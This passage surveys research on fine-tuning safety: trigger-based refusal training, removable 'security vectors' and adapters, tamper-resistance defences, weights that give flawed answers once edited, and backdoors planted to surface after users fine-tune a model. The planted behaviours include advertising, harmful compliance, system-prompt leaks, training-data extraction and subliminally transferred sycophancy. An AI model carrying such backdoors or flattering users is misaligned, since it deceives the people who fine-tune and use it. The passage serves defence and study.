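A provider can add refusals to the customer's data, but a few refusals may not outweigh the harmful examples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, made a few refusals go further by tying them to a trigger, as an attacker would with poisoned examples:

1. The provider writes a small set of harmful requests with safe answers and puts a secret prompt in front of each.
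2. It mixes these with the customer's data and fine-tunes the model as usual.
3. When the model is in use, the provider adds the secret prompt to every query.

The customer's harmful examples strengthen the trigger, because they show the model that harmful answers go with queries that lack the secret prompt.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 100 harmful examples and 11 refusals, one for each category of harm. The secret prompt was 150 random tokens. The table shows how often the models answered harmful requests without using a recognisable refusal phrase.

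| Model | Before fine-tuning | Harmful examples only | With 11 plain refusals | With 11 refusals and the secret prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.3% | 94.9% | 34.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5.5% | 75.6% | 60.0% | 14.9% |

The plain refusals alone produced much of the improvement on Llama 2 but little of it on GPT-3.5, where most of it came from the secret prompt.

Two controls on Llama 2 show that the model had learned the trigger. The rate rose from 3.6% to 26.2% when the researchers left out the secret prompt at inference. Adding the prompt to queries to a model trained with plain refusals hardly changed the rate (33.1%), so the random tokens don't cause refusals by themselves.

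A customer with a legitimate purpose would upload mostly ordinary data, so the researchers also mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 examples of summarising conversations. Without protection, Llama 2 then answered 72.0% of harmful requests. Plain refusals reduced this to 22.6%, and the secret prompt reduced it to 10.6%. After fine-tuning on the summaries alone, the model answered 6.6%. The protection slightly lowered the score for summaries, from 0.48 to 0.46, and in a similar test the score for writing database queries fell from 0.95 to 0.91.

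The provider also has to process 150 extra tokens with every query and keep them secret. A customer who knew the prompt could put it in front of harmful examples, giving the model counterexamples to the link between the prompt and refusals. Random tokens are hard to guess, and they also worked better than meaningful prompts, which left rates of 7.3% and 7.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that random tokens are easier for the model to learn as a trigger because they stand out more.

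A customer could also train the model to give harmful answers whenever a query contains a trigger of their own. Such a query would then include both the trigger and the secret prompt, and the model would answer safely only if the secret prompt had the stronger effect.

### Removable weights that supply the unwanted trait

A small set of removable weights can supply the unwanted trait during training instead of an inoculation prompt. Zhou, Lu and colleagues tried this in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (2023), two years before the papers on inoculation prompting, and called the weights *security vectors*.

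They first trained a LoRA adapter on 100 harmful examples until the model gave harmful answers whenever the adapter was attached. They then fine-tuned the model on other data with the adapter attached but frozen, so that only the model's own parameters could change. Because the adapter already produced harmful answers, the loss on harmful examples was low and these examples changed the model little. Finally, they removed the adapter.

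The researchers trained the adapter with the min-min objective from Huang and colleagues' work on unlearnable images, replacing the noise with the adapter. They updated the adapter several times for each model update so that it would keep the loss low as the model changed.

The table shows the share of answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat that received the highest harmfulness rating from GPT-3.5, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

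| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With security vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 23% | 0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 47% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 55% | 0% |
| 10 examples teaching total obedience, none openly harmful | 60% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples and a new task | 54% | 0% |

The new task was to recall facts about 100 invented people in a fixed format, and the model learned it perfectly with the vectors attached. Performance on general knowledge barely changed. Accuracy on school maths fell from 22.2% to 20.5% after training on 1,000 harmful examples with the vectors, and to 19.6% without them. After the obedience training, the protected model had learned to call itself an obedient agent but still refused harmful requests.

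The protection weakened when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned at five times the learning rate they had used to make the vectors. New vectors made at the higher rate worked, and a provider who runs the training can match the two rates. The openly harmful examples came from the same collection as the 100 used to make the vectors, so the test is weaker evidence about other kinds of harmful data, although the obedience examples gave one encouraging result.

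#### Separating two traits

A method that stops a model from learning in general will also block unwanted traits, so *Inoculation Adapters* tested whether removable weights could block one trait while the model learned another from the same answers. The method trains one adapter on the unwanted trait, freezes it, and then trains a second adapter on data with both traits. Only the second adapter stays in the finished model.

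The researchers compared this method with four others, including inoculation prompting, in nine set-ups with models from five families. On average, the plain version strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting did. Two variants, which learn how strongly to apply the frozen adapter to each input, kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. The confidence intervals were wide, so it is unclear how much better the method is than the alternatives.

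An adapter's advantage over a prompt is clearest for traits that a prompt can't bring out. In one set-up, the training answers were in French and encoded with a letter-shifting cipher, and the aim was to teach only the French. Instructing the model to use the cipher had little effect because it didn't know how. With an adapter that could already use the cipher, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though all the French it saw in this training was encoded.

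The adapter's content mattered. A random adapter of the same magnitude gave about the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter for an unrelated trait reduced both traits somewhat, perhaps because part of what the model learned came to depend on the adapter being present, much as traits can come to depend on a fixed prompt.

Users can't restore a removed adapter by typing a prompt. The researchers tested three set-ups where inoculation prompting had left accidental cues. They found none after training with the plain adapter instead, and weaker ones with the two variants. An automated search for harmful prompts also found no new cues in models trained with the plain adapter or the simpler variant. The researchers consider this weak evidence that none exist.

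The method needs an extra training stage and examples of the unwanted trait. These examples don't have to match the main task, since adapters trained on other subjects worked about as well. But the developer must choose a variant before training, without knowing which will give the best balance.

### Training outside the provider's control

Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the added refusals, the secret prompt and the removable adapter. The publisher therefore has to build any protection into the weights before release, without knowing what training will follow.

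Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen such defences. Some try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others try to make harmful training ruin the model's general abilities, so that the attacker ends up with nothing useful. Several simulate an attack during their own training:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′),

where θ stands for the weights to be released and θ′ for the same weights after a simulated attack. L_align is low if the released model is safe and useful. R is low if the attacked model has the property the defender wants, such as still refusing harmful requests, and λ sets how much this counts. Simulating a long attack at every step would be expensive, so the simulated attack is short, sometimes a single update. A real attacker can make thousands.

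Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers for three passes at each of three learning rates, which gave 72 runs. At 21 points in each run, they measured the model's general ability and had a judge model score its answers to 1,000 other harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1.

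All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than the one at release. The average increase was 0.372, but the smallest was only 0.022, so this count alone is weak evidence of how well the defences worked. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

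Some results were better for the defender. The table shows four cases at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | General accuracy: release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.393 | 45.1% → 53.7% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 57.4% → 50.1% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 45.5% → 25.5% |
| VAA on Zephyr | Below 0.07 | 42.5% → 37.8% |

With Vaccine on Llama 2, the attacker got a model that was both more harmful and more capable. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness rose but the model lost much of its ability, which makes it less useful to an attacker. Only VAA on Zephyr kept harmfulness low at all three learning rates. But the defended Zephyr was already much weaker at release than the undefended one, which scored 66.4%, so the defense would have hurt honest users too.

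The experiment used one run per condition and one collection of harmful data, and a longer attack might also defeat VAA on Zephyr. Even so, the attack was simple and wasn't tailored to any particular defence. Earlier work by Qi and colleagues found that two other defences could fail after changes as small as a different random seed. A publisher should therefore assume that these methods only delay a determined attacker.

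### A plant in the weights

In *Fool's Gold* (August 2026), Russinovich, who works at Microsoft Azure, describes a different defence. The trained models refuse hazardous requests as usual, but if someone edits the weights to remove the refusals, many of the resulting answers contain serious errors, and nothing indicates which ones are wrong. This behaviour is conditional, but its trigger is a change to the weights rather than a word in the prompt.

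During training, the program simulates the removal of refusals and teaches the altered model to give flawed answers, while training the unaltered model to keep its original behaviour. Russinovich tested the principle with a harmless marker phrase. A model trained this way produced the marker in 0.55% of responses before its weights were edited and in 99.98% afterwards. When the same model learned the marker without the simulation, the pattern reversed, with the marker appearing in 78.31% of responses before the edit and 0.14% afterwards.

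Seven of the eight models Russinovich tested met targets set in advance. After their refusals were removed, 51% to 90% of their answers to hazardous requests contained an error that, according to a judge model, would make the procedure fail. That share was 27 to 84 percentage points higher than in undefended models after the same kind of edit. The models still gave some correct answers, and repeated sampling recovered far more correct information from some models than from others.

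An attacker can undo much of the defence's effect with correct information from elsewhere. A public copy of the original model makes the defence pointless, so it suits only models whose original version has never been public. It also doesn't help against someone who gets past the refusals with a clever prompt, without changing the weights.

Training took about 30 hours for a model with 31 billion parameters. The larger drawback may be that people who download an edited version for innocent reasons receive confident falsehoods. Flawed answers can also be dangerous to follow. In an audit, 6.9% of the defended models' outputs potentially increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. One of the eight models also made more errors about ordinary laboratory procedures before any edit. Russinovich argues that publishers who use the defence would need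 to disclose it.

### What fine-tuners inherit

A publisher could use the same kind of simulation against the people who download a model. In *Watch your steps* (2025), Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues planted behaviours that stay hidden until someone else fine-tunes the model. Their training method simulates 50 steps of ordinary fine-tuning and rewards the unwanted behaviour only in the model those steps produce. It also keeps the released model's behaviour normal. Random changes to the weights make the effect less dependent on the details of later training.

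The researchers then fine-tuned the planted models for 2,000 steps on four unpoisoned public data sets. The table shows how often the models inserted an advertisement or complied with harmful requests.

| Model and planted behaviour | Before fine-tuning | General instructions | Programming | Maths | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters: advertising | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
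| Phi-2: advertising | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion: harmful compliance | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion: nothing planted | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |

The last row shows that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody has planted anything. The planted feature accounts for only the difference between the last two rows, which is still large for every data set.

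Advertising almost never appeared after fine-tuning on general instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues say the planted behaviour appears if it doesn't conflict with the user's task. The many ordinary answers without advertisements in general instruction data may act as counterexamples. These answers would protect less against harmful compliance if few of them refused a harmful request.

An attacker using this method has an easier task than a publisher trying to prevent harmful fine-tuning, because the publisher's defence must withstand every attack, while the planted feature is a threat even if it appears in only a fair share of users' training runs. But these models were small, and planting the feature often lowered their general performance. For example, Phi-2's accuracy on school science questions fell from 76.3% to 66.5%.

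The idea appeared earlier in image recognition, where some hidden backdoors relied on users leaving part of the network frozen. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) extends the idea to vision models that users fine-tune in full.

A backdoor in a base model that is triggered by something in the input can also survive fine-tuning unnoticed. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger and made a model reveal its system prompt. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles, an unrelated task, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so a test of the new task would not have raised suspicion.

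*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that lets a base model's publisher extract examples from the data a user later fine-tunes it on. The extracted text matched the private data more closely the longer the user trained, up to the ten passes tested. The trigger was an instruction very unlike those in the user's data, so fine-tuning did little to weaken the model's response to it.

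Defences usually address only one of these routes. When Li, Liu and colleagues paired attacks with defences designed for other stages of fine-tuning, the defences rarely worked. Attacks didn't always work in new settings either. Some attacks that edit weights directly had less effect on recent open models, and a backdoor that spread almost perfectly between languages in larger models failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

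### Documented cases

There appears to be no documented case of someone outside a research setting planting a learned feature in a language model and using it against the people who fine-tuned or ran the model. The known incidents on model-sharing sites involve conventional malware.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports the largest search, a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a program for controlling Windows computers at the end of the model files. A later change to the chat template, the text that software wraps around each prompt, made the models print a command for unpacking the program.

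This worked without the weights having to learn anything. But the case shows that a publisher of open weights can keep some influence over prompts, because users often run the template that comes with the file. The scan also provides little evidence about learned backdoors, which consist of ordinary-looking numbers among billions of others.

Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian news article *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* that attackers published fake copies of the Qwen2 model that mined cryptocurrency on people's computers. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

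Planting a learned behaviour is cheap. According to Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, a security researcher planted one in an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in November, in *Trained to betray* on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned data sets and models could make coding agents run an attacker's programs.

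### What a careful fine-tuner can check

Someone who fine-tunes an open model on public data can look for problems in both. None of these checks is sufficient, but they catch different things:

- **The files.** Download the model from its original publisher, confirm that the files match the published versions, and read the chat template. This guards against fakes and later changes, but not against a dishonest publisher.
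- **The base model's scores.** Compare a modified copy with the original on general tests. The hidden plants in Phi-2 would have shown up as a loss of several points on most tests, although an honest modification can have the same effect.
- **Words in the data.** Count which words occur unusually often with one label or kind of answer. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, proposed this as a way to find trigger words. It is less suited to triggers that consist of a style or topic.
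- **The model after fine-tuning.** Repeat the safety tests, because a plant like the one by Gloaguen and colleagues is invisible beforehand. Include ordinary questions outside the task and prompts that resemble the training data.
- **A second base model.** Fine-tune another publisher's model on the same data. If only one of the two results inserts advertisements, the cause is more likely to be its base model than the data.
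- **Further training on trusted data.** Raghuram and colleagues also proposed this to weaken a backdoor. The survival of the input-length trigger shows that it may only partly work, particularly if the trusted data contain nothing that contradicts the planted behaviour.

A customer of a hosted service can check the data and test the result, but can't inspect the weights or see what the provider adds to the training data and prompts.

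Reading the data may not be enough if another model wrote them. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained a GPT-2 model to agree with users who were wrong, then had it write sequences of random numbers. They fine-tuned a second GPT-2, which had learned to correct users, on these numbers. After about 250 sequences, the second model agreed with wrong statements about 94% of the time, an increase of more than 50 percentage points. The researchers measured agreement with a rough test of text similarity, and GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so the effect in current models could be quite different. But neither a word count nor a human reader would have found sycophancy in lists of numbers. A fine-tuner who uses synthetic data should also find out which model wrote the data and how that model was trained.
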